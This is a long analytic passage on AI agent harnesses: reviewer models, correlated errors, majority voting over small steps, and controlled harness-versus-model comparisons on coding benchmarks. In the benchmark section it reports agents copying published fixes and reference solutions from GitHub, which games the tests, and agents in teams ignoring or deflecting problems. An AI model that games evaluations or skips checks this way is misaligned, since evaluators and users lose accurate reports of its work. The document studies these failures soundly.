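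A person can check the specification instead, which is often much less work than checking the result. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long, while the proof is 17 million lines. The saving disappears if the specification grows as long as the program, or if an agent produces 1,200 theorems that nobody reads. Someone who cannot read the formal language will also find it hard to judge even a short specification. The shop's owner would learn little from a theorem, but could easily answer a question such as "130 rows say 'Refunded' with a capital R; should I leave those out too?"

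Stronger models should be better at finding such questions, and at working out the answers when the files contain them. When the answer is an unwritten policy, as with store credit, the agent still has to ask.

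## A second model as reviewer

Tests can't establish whether a report answers its question, or whether a repair fits the rest of a program. A harness can assign these judgements to a separate reviewer, usually another language model, and require the agent that did the work to respond to the reviewer's objections.

A separate reviewer should avoid the leniency that models show towards work they have just produced, though it can still favour work that resembles its own. It also starts without the first model's failed attempts in its context window. A new conversation with the same model has both advantages, but Song found that this helped little. A different model may also have learned different things in training, which matters most when the error comes from a false belief. In the shop, a second model might check for several spellings of "refunded", unless it shared the first model's assumption.

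### How often author and reviewer both err

Let $a$ be the chance that the author's work is wrong, and $b$ the chance that the reviewer's verdict is wrong, either because it accepts wrong work or because it rejects correct work. The chance that both err on the same task is

$$P(\text{both err}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 the reviewer errs on exactly the tasks the author gets wrong. When both err, wrong work gets through. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2, the square root is 0.16, which gives these results for 100 tasks:

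| $\rho$ | Wrong work accepted | Wrong work caught | Correct work rejected | Accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 86% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The reviewer's verdict is right 80% of the time in every row, but the detection rate falls from 80% to 40% and then to zero. In the last row, the reviewer accepts everything. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a reviewer's usefulness unless we also know how its errors relate to the author's.

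Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output, on the assumption that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Over a million test cases, most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the task, and changing the reviewer will not remove it.

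### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

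These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of $\rho$. They matter when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the author's, because it will approve any wrong answer that it also reached. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the correct answer as wrong.

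Choosing a reviewer from another company removes only some of the shared errors. On HELM, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points and the same increase in accuracy about 5.

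Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so $\kappa$ is 0 for independent models and positive for models that agree more often. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The average $\kappa$ rose clearly with accuracy.

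In the same study, nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

Errors in the answer keys could account for some of the trend. If two strong models both give the right answer and the key marks it wrong, they appear to share a mistake. As models improve, such cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025. An agent that can open files and run programs has more ways to discover its mistakes, so its errors may be less correlated with a reviewer's than in these tests.

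### Reviewers from other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested how relatedness affects checking, using 37 open models and nine sets of questions. It measures a checker's value as

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

The maximum gain from having an author model retry until a checker accepts its answer was largest when the two models came from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that solved the problems better accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Checkers also accepted wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike.

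Part of the advantage of unrelated checkers comes from which models they check. A strong model checking its own answers has few errors to find, and those are probably hard to spot, while many of the models it checks from other families are weaker. If a model is already right 95% of the time, no checker can raise its accuracy by more than 5 points.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* avoids this problem because every reviewer read the same 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors, from Song's earlier test. One review by Opus in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, depending on which runs were paired. Two Opus reviews together found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

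GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The share of errors found by two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4 points lower than a mixed pair's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the headline pairing, Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so the formula gives a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.3. The two models missed partly different errors, but their reviews were well short of independent.

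Results also varied with the kind of work under review. All the outside reviewers did better than Opus on tutorials, but Opus in a new session did best on code. Outside models also have their own gaps in knowledge. About 7% of the outside reviewers' false objections treated a real tool or feature as non-existent, apparently because the reviewer's training had not covered it.

Giving the reviewers different evidence may help more than giving them different training. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which several models voted on risky proposals. They approved 62.9% when they all read the same evidence and 22.9% when they had independent sources. These figures come from the experiment's abstract, so they are weaker evidence than the other results here. They fit the shop example, where ten different models reading the same five rows could not have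 seen the capital R.

### Independence or strength

Dastidar argues that a check's value comes from the checker's independence and specialisation. Leni's spreadsheet check used a small model to compare recalculated values with the task. When Dastidar gave that comparison to Claude Opus 4.6, which had edited the workbooks, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. In a second test, where the agent had to reject questions built on invented facts, the rate of correct rejections fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when the main model replaced another small checker.

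Both comparisons are preliminary and rest on single runs, and a difference of four tasks in 400 could be chance. The small spreadsheet checker learned from explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6, so its training was not independent of that model. Its advantage, if real, may have come from practice at one narrow job or from not having written the workbook. Dastidar would need to test a strong general model from another company to separate these explanations, and the evaluation did not include one.

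Independence also has a drawback if the only independent reviewer is weak. Suppose again that the author gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong. One reviewer gives a wrong verdict 10% of the time, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the author's. Another gives a wrong verdict 40% of the time, independently of the author.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, correlated | 8 | 2 |
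| Weak, independent | 8 | 32 |

The two reviewers catch the same number of errors, but the weak one also sends back 32 pieces of correct work. The author could introduce an error when revising any of these. Comparing only detection rates would miss this difference.

The best test of reviewer strength comes from Ye and colleagues, who used reviewers during the work, without any training. One copy of a model proposed each action and another copy approved or replaced it before it took effect. The reviewer either had no special guidance or consulted advice adapted from the specialised harness. The table shows the results on 100 chemistry tasks, with the strongest model first. The first two columns of results are for runs without a reviewer.

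| Model | Minimal harness | Review without guidance | Review with guidance | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 53% | 67% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 30% | 60% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 32% | 57% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% | 12% | 36% | 48% |

Guided review scored 1 and 4 points higher than the specialised harness with the two strongest models, and 1 and 12 points lower with the other two. The weakest reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it saw, and Ye and colleagues judged its changes harmful on balance. Guided review still raised that model's score from 16% to 36%, so the guidance was useful, but ordinary code applied it more reliably than a weak model did. Differences of a few points on 100 tasks may be due to chance, and even the 12-point loss is not conclusive by itself, although the pattern across the four models is consistent with it.

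Review added very little without the guidance. Across three kinds of task and the two strongest models, unguided review raised the average score by 0.6 points over the minimal harness, and guided review raised it by 12.5. The reviewer had the same weights as the author in every case, so the larger gain came from the guidance on what to look for rather than from different training. With guided review, a chemistry run took about 2.4 times as long as in the minimal harness.

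Other evidence also counts against weak reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no higher as a reviewer than Opus did when reviewing its own work. Jain's outside checkers showed the same pattern, though the differences were only two or three problems. Different training does not make up for poor judgement, although a small model can still be good at reviewing one narrow kind of work, as Leni's may have been.

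### Disagreement as a guide to checking

A reviewer of a long report cannot trace every figure to its source, so it has to choose what to check. VeriHarness, by Zhang and colleagues, has the author model complete the task ten times and uses the results to make that choice. One copy of the model finds the claims on which the ten results differ and looks for evidence to settle them. Another copy, in a separate conversation, tries to refute claims that all ten results share. A third copy, in its own conversation, combines the findings, selects the best result and corrects it. None of the copies is given a reference answer.

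Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a company's revenue. Two results cite a draft report and give 100 million dollars, while a third cites the final report and gives 120 million dollars. The disagreement prompts a check of the version history, which shows that the final report replaced the draft. The currency is also wrong, but a vote would confirm it because all three results use dollars. Only the search for shared errors reveals that the source uses euros.

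The researchers tested the system on five sets of office and coding tasks, with the same model as author and reviewer throughout. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Reviewer with tools but no special procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
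| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness scored more than six points higher than a single attempt with each model. Voting over the same ten results gained less than a point, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement. Access to files and tools accounted for about half of the gain from selection. The rest came from the procedure and from a library of written advice on common faults and how to check for them. Without that library, the full system's score with Opus fell from 56.1 to 53.8.

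The system also worked best when the attempts disagreed. On one set of tasks, its choice among Opus's results scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the ten results differed, but only 0.6 points above it when they agreed. The copy that looked for shared errors never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right. It missed many shared errors, however, and in about 70% of those cases it had checked a correct intermediate result while the error lay in a later step. When Zhang and colleagues let the system extend its advice from past failures, the new advice included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the ten results.

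So review can help an agent even when the reviewer is the same model, provided it looks for new evidence in the right places. This requires ten attempts plus the review, which cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus for selection alone, and about three times as much with corrections. Attempts by different models might disagree more often and so expose more of the shared errors, but the experiment did not test this because it used one model at a time.

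### When everyone expects someone else to check

A reviewer can also change how the author works. Srinivasan and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored or deflected problems. The researchers attribute part of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead.

An agent may check its own work less carefully when it has a reviewer, which can cancel the benefit of the second check. Suppose an agent working alone catches 60% of its errors and misses 40%. With a reviewer, it catches only 40% and misses 60%. If the reviewer then catches 30% of the missed errors, 42% of all the errors remain, slightly more than when the agent worked alone. Someone who measured only the reviewer's detection rate would conclude that adding the reviewer had helped.

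Asking the agents to criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did giving the team a shared document of its safety requirements. The experiments used only Claude models and tested safe behaviour rather than accuracy in general, so it is uncertain how far these remedies extend to ordinary errors. The results are a reason to keep the authoring agent's own checks compulsory in a harness with a reviewer, and to measure the errors left in the final work with and without the reviewer.

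## Splitting a task into small steps and voting on each

A harness can divide a task into very small steps, have a model do each step several times, and accept the answer that wins a vote. Voting checks each step as the agent works, whereas a reviewer usually judges the finished work. In 2025, a small, cheap model used this method to make more than a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake. This is the strongest evidence that structure can make up for a weaker model.

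### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea comes from early computing. A computer in the early 1950s contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, John von Neumann worked out how to get reliable results from such parts.

His basic method feeds the same data to three copies of a machine and takes the majority output. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability $\varepsilon$. The error rate after the vote is

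$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, at least two of the three are wrong 2.8% of the time. A vote counter that fails 1% of the time raises the error rate to 3.7%, still well below 10%. But if the counter fails one time in six or more, repeated votes push the error rate towards 50%, no better than a coin toss. To make the method work for any machine, von Neumann needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time.

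The method also roughly triples the number of parts for each extra step in a calculation, which soon becomes impractical. He therefore proposed replacing every wire with a large bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. That was also impractical, but once the parts are good enough, reliability grows much faster than bundle size. Making these bundles 25% larger would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

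Two of his assumptions matter for language models. He assumed that the engineer first designs the machine as though its parts were perfect, so the extra copies correct errors from failing parts but not from a faulty design. He also assumed that every part has the same constant error rate, an assumption he called unrealistic.

### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely beyond about eight disks. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cites this as further evidence that such models cannot reason reliably about problems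 unlike those in their training.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their harness, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. It gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no other history.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results from it.
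3. The harness discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. A position that does not contain every disk exactly once also counts as malformed.
4. It keeps asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place.

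Using a fresh call for each move keeps earlier mistakes out of the context window. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model working through a puzzle in one continuous text made errors on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one, although hard steps occurring close together could explain part of the difference.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any series of votes that the right answer wins contains some number $w$ of wrong votes and $w + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a series that the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The winning series is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever $w$ is. The odds in favour of the right answer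 are therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$ to 1, which gives

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The table applies this to a model that gets 99% of its steps right.

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of a wrong step | No error in a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
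| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required vote lead by one makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer and requires about one more call per step. The lead therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The steps must be small to keep voting cheap, because a vote on several steps at once is right only if every step is right. With the same model and the same voting lead, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that giving each call 100 moves instead of one would cost about 2.7 times as much, and giving it 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

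The researchers tested several models on a sample of moves before the main run. Small models without reasoning training made about as few errors as more advanced ones, so they chose GPT-4.1-mini, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Its error rate was around one in a thousand for answers of normal length. They wanted at least a 95% chance of a perfect run, so they required the winning answer to lead by three votes. According to their formula, that lead is enough for any error rate below about 0.37%. The run took more than three million calls, and every move was correct.

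Without voting, a model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have the same 95% chance. Reaching that rate from one in a thousand would take more than 14 halvings, whereas MAKER achieved the same chance by asking the model about three times per move. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, concludes that this kind of structure can make AI reliable at "levels unreachable by single LLMs".

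### A short program does the same job

That conclusion holds only for models without tools. The strategy in MAKER's instructions is already an algorithm, and a program of a few lines could apply it a million times in seconds. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that the models that fail to list the moves can write a Python function to produce the whole solution. An agent that can run code would need one good program instead of three million calls, and a second short program could confirm that every move was legal.

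Meyerson and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that the puzzle offers a clean way to measure how well models carry out long sequences of steps, and that solving it was not the goal. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but excluding the tool that a capable agent would choose still weakens the comparison between the two routes.

Voting is better suited to steps that need a model's judgement. Suppose the shop's till recorded refunds as free text, such as "customer brought it back". No simple program could sort those rows reliably, but a harness could ask a model about each of the 4,000 rows until one answer led by three votes, which would take about 12,000 calls. Voting still couldn't determine an unwritten policy, such as the one on store credit.

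### When most votes are wrong

According to the formula, voting makes a step less likely to succeed when $p$ is below one half. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and its wrong votes all agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of success to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which is favorable to MAKER, points out that MAKER's votes are repeated random samples rather than checks that establish whether an answer is right.

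MAKER came closest to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The harness writes each peg as a list with the bottom disk first. In some answers, the model mistook disk 14, the first number on the third peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, although disk 2 was on top. These answers gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates and split the vote for the wrong move. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed that it was the model's most common one.

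When the harness accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed many of these shared errors, which probably mattered more than the small drop in the average error rate.

Pushkin and Abbé tried the same approach on a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of $n$ pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. They gave the models the strategy, made a separate call for each move, and required a lead of three votes. The table shows how often o4-mini, an older reasoning model, solved the whole puzzle. LEAD is Pushkin and Abbé's improved method.

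| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The method completed a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed within 200 in the Checkers puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step that Pushkin and Abbé measured. In the larger Checkers puzzles, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Those few steps determine the outcome because, as *Odds Law* (2026) proves, a chain in which every step must be right can be no more reliable than its least reliable step, whether or not the errors are independent.

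However, this was not a full test of MAKER, because it left out the rule for discarding malformed answers. On the hardest steps that Pushkin and Abbé examined, o4-mini's main error was to drop one piece from a long row of identical pieces, which made the board too short. MAKER's format check rejects any position with a missing disk. More votes from the same model could not fix these steps, but a similar check that counted the pieces probably would have, by removing most of the votes with this error.

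LEAD instead gives the model a little more context. If the first votes on a move all agree, LEAD accepts the move. If they differ, it has the model play eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, drops any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, and votes on what remains. The model often gets a move right as part of a longer sequence even when it gets that move wrong in isolation. With 13 pieces per side, LEAD used 4.7 times as many tokens as plain voting.

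LEAD identifies hard steps by disagreement among the votes, so it misses an error when all the votes agree on it. With GPT-5.2 and 17 pieces per side, the first votes agreed on wrong moves so often that the normal settings would have solved almost no puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70 and reached 80%, but used about 21 times as many tokens as plain voting. They also found that different models mostly struggled with different steps, so a vote among several models might expose more of these errors.

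### When nobody knows the steps in advance

Cognizant describes MAKER's achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers defined the steps in advance, each step had one correct answer under the strategy, and the disk positions contained all the information needed for the next call. Few tasks given to agents meet all three conditions. Repairing a program, for example, requires working out the steps, and a later step may depend on information the agent didn't record earlier.

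Meyerson and colleagues began to address this problem with a version that chooses its own steps. GPT-4.1-mini proposed several ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, and other calls to the model voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to a fixed depth, solved the smallest tasks and combined the results. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those of two six-digit numbers. The model found usable splits, but multiplication is a favorable test because there are standard ways to split it and each problem has a single right answer.

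Early mistakes are harder to recover from in research-level mathematics. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system that writes formal proofs by dividing them into lemmas, smaller statements to prove separately. One problem asked for a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, and most of the lemmas depended on an early choice of curve. A version that could only keep splitting the task got stuck on a construction that did not work. The full system, running Claude Fable 5, also began with a bad curve, but it traced two failing lemmas back to that choice. It replaced the curve, discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of which it had already proved, and finished the proof 1.4 hours later.

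Maestro's developers picked this case to show their system's strengths, so it is not evidence of how often such rescues happen. But it shows that correct steps are not enough, because the 19 proved lemmas were useless. Voting on how to split the task might not have helped either, since both versions began with a choice that failed, and voting favours whatever the model proposes most often.

*MarkovSim* (2026) describes a harness that builds computer simulations step by step and checks each step before going on. Across 18 runs, it made 134 corrections, 117 of them within the step where the fault arose. Eight faults passed their own step's check and were found only later. Two of the eight were in the plan, where a later step needed a detail that the plan had left out. Both failed runs involved a fault that had passed its own step's check. *MarkovSim* concludes that stricter checks within a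 step cannot remove faults in the plan or conflicts between steps, so the agent has to be able to reopen work it has already accepted, but MAKER has no way to do this.

A better-trained model may also choose better splits. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) argues that models are weak at dividing long inputs because their training does not teach it, and that reinforcement learning on a modest budget explores too little to find good strategies. Its remedy is to train a model on worked examples of strategies such as combining partial results when order does not matter and carrying a running state forward when it does. The harness then lets the model choose the split.

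## Harness against model in controlled comparisons

Papers that introduce a voting scheme, a reviewer or a new set of tools usually report a higher score with the same model. To compare that gain with the gain from a better model, an experimenter has to change either the harness or the model and keep everything else the same, including the tasks, time limit and budget. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with coding agents.

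### Why leaderboard gaps mislead

On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, Hu and colleagues found a gap of 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst harness for a single model, and a gap of 22.8 points between Claude models in a single harness. These figures are only limited evidence that the harness matters about as much as the model, because they don't come from a controlled experiment. Each team picks its own settings and limits, can adjust its harness until it does well on the benchmark, and often reports a single run.

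Token use can differ enormously between harnesses running the same model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite two results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a command-line benchmark, 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens. Scores can also depend on how completely a harness is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

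Some agents find the answers online. In that paper's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied the reference solution on 351 tasks it seemed to have solved. It solved only 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. A harness with a better web tool would score higher on such tasks without making the agent a better programmer.

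Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 141 of those, a hidden test required something that was not in the instructions, so an agent would pass or fail largely by luck. For example, one test checked for the name "Sample", although an agent that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app".

### Reruns as a yardstick

*What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Because scores can vary without any change to the agent, the paper's own experiment compares each harness change with a plain rerun.

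It tested seven models in three harnesses. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, the command line, and never condenses the history. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table covers 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and shows how often a task's outcome changed between two runs.

| Difference between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
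|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% |
| Harness | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

Changing the harness altered no more outcomes than rerunning the same agent, while changing the model altered twice as many. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

The same experiment shows that a single run can mislead. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempted the larger set of tasks, its scores in the three harnesses differed by no more than 0.2 points. On the second attempt, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a harness effect if that had been the only run.

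Some harness effects were larger, but their direction depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

These results do not refute the Binding Constraint Thesis of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, which covers only models of similar strength. The seven models differed widely in strength, but four had similar scores on the hard tasks. For each of those four, the average scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by between 2.5 and 6.5 tasks out of 45. Within each harness, the best and worst of the four models differed by between 3 and 9 tasks. Reruns alone differed by up to 3 tasks, so the data are too limited to show whether harness or model matters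 more among similar models.

### Gains that shrink as models improve

Hu and colleagues tested whether an elaborate harness helps weak models more than strong ones. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode on 300 software repairs from the original SWE-Bench Pro, without network access. OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.7 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode gave the weakest little help and the middle ones more. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two harnesses scored 34.3% and 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model cannot use the extra tools reliably and that a strong one can often manage without them.

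The Qwen trend is weak evidence by itself. The lead narrowed by 3.3 points, or ten tasks out of 300. If about 10% of outcomes differ between two runs by chance, each lead has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the change between them has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Older leaderboard results show the same trend more strongly. OpenHands, another elaborate harness, led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of the drop is expected because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix, but OpenHands also removed a smaller share of those failures, 16% with the newer model compared with 29% with the older one.

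The most thorough case for simple harnesses comes from machine-learning contests. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) uses MLE-bench, a benchmark of past contests from the website Kaggle. An agent builds a system that makes predictions from data, and its result earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entries. The researchers kept the model, hardware and time limit fixed and added parts of a harness one at a time.

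Letting the model read files and run code directly had by far the largest effect. Before that, it could only write a complete script and see the error message if the script crashed. The researchers then tried four rules for deciding which earlier solution to improve next. The rules differed by at most 2.7 percentile points in the human ranking, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Next they removed the rules and let the model work in one session for 24 hours. Their harness, Malena, only told it to continue when it stopped and gave it tools to record a submission, check the remaining time and run background jobs. This version won significantly more medals than the model did under any of the four rules. Running three sessions in parallel brought no clear gain. When the parallel sessions could send one another messages, the medal rate on 14 selected tasks was 33.3%, compared with 55.7% for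 a single session.

Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published harnesses built for this kind of work. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. None of the four significantly outperformed Malena with any leading model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses did better on average, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers built Malena and may have tuned it more carefully than the other harnesses, but they fixed faults in the others and tested different settings for them.

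This result supports the view that better models will make harnesses unnecessary, as does Rajasekaran's experience of removing parts of a harness at Anthropic. However, an agent in a contest can check its work fairly objectively from the start by scoring each attempt on data it has set aside. Rajasekaran's agents had no such score, and he kept the separate evaluator.

*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), a smaller analysis in a blog post, covers newer models. It uses results that the software company Ramp published for 13 models, each run in its maker's harness and in a generic one that offered only a command line. GPT-6 Luna scored 9.8 points lower in the generic harness than in its maker's, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.4 lower, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 higher. Models with a higher score on a general intelligence index tended to lose less. The p-value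 was 0.051, so a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time if there were no relationship. The index explained 30% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.304$), and some models with almost the same index score had very different results. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models perform better in their own vendor's harness than in a neutral one, using 80 private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. It found no clear difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's harness (−4.4 to +6.9). The intervals are wide enough that either the vendor's harness or the neutral one could still have an advantage of several points.

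The small average for Opus also conceals two large differences. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 problems from programming contests:

$$\tfrac{61}{80}(-9.0) + \tfrac{19}{80}(23.7) \approx -1.2$$

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm it. If it holds, an average near zero could just reflect the mixture of tasks, and does not mean that the harness makes no difference.

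### Where the harness still matters

On more open-ended work, Hu and colleagues found the reverse of the pattern on software repairs. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a program it can run and must write a new one that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers found a similar threshold on 54 tasks in which agents had to navigate an existing software project and use it for a stated goal.

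They then ran the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. NanoHarness is their version of mini-SWE-agent with five kinds of additions.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

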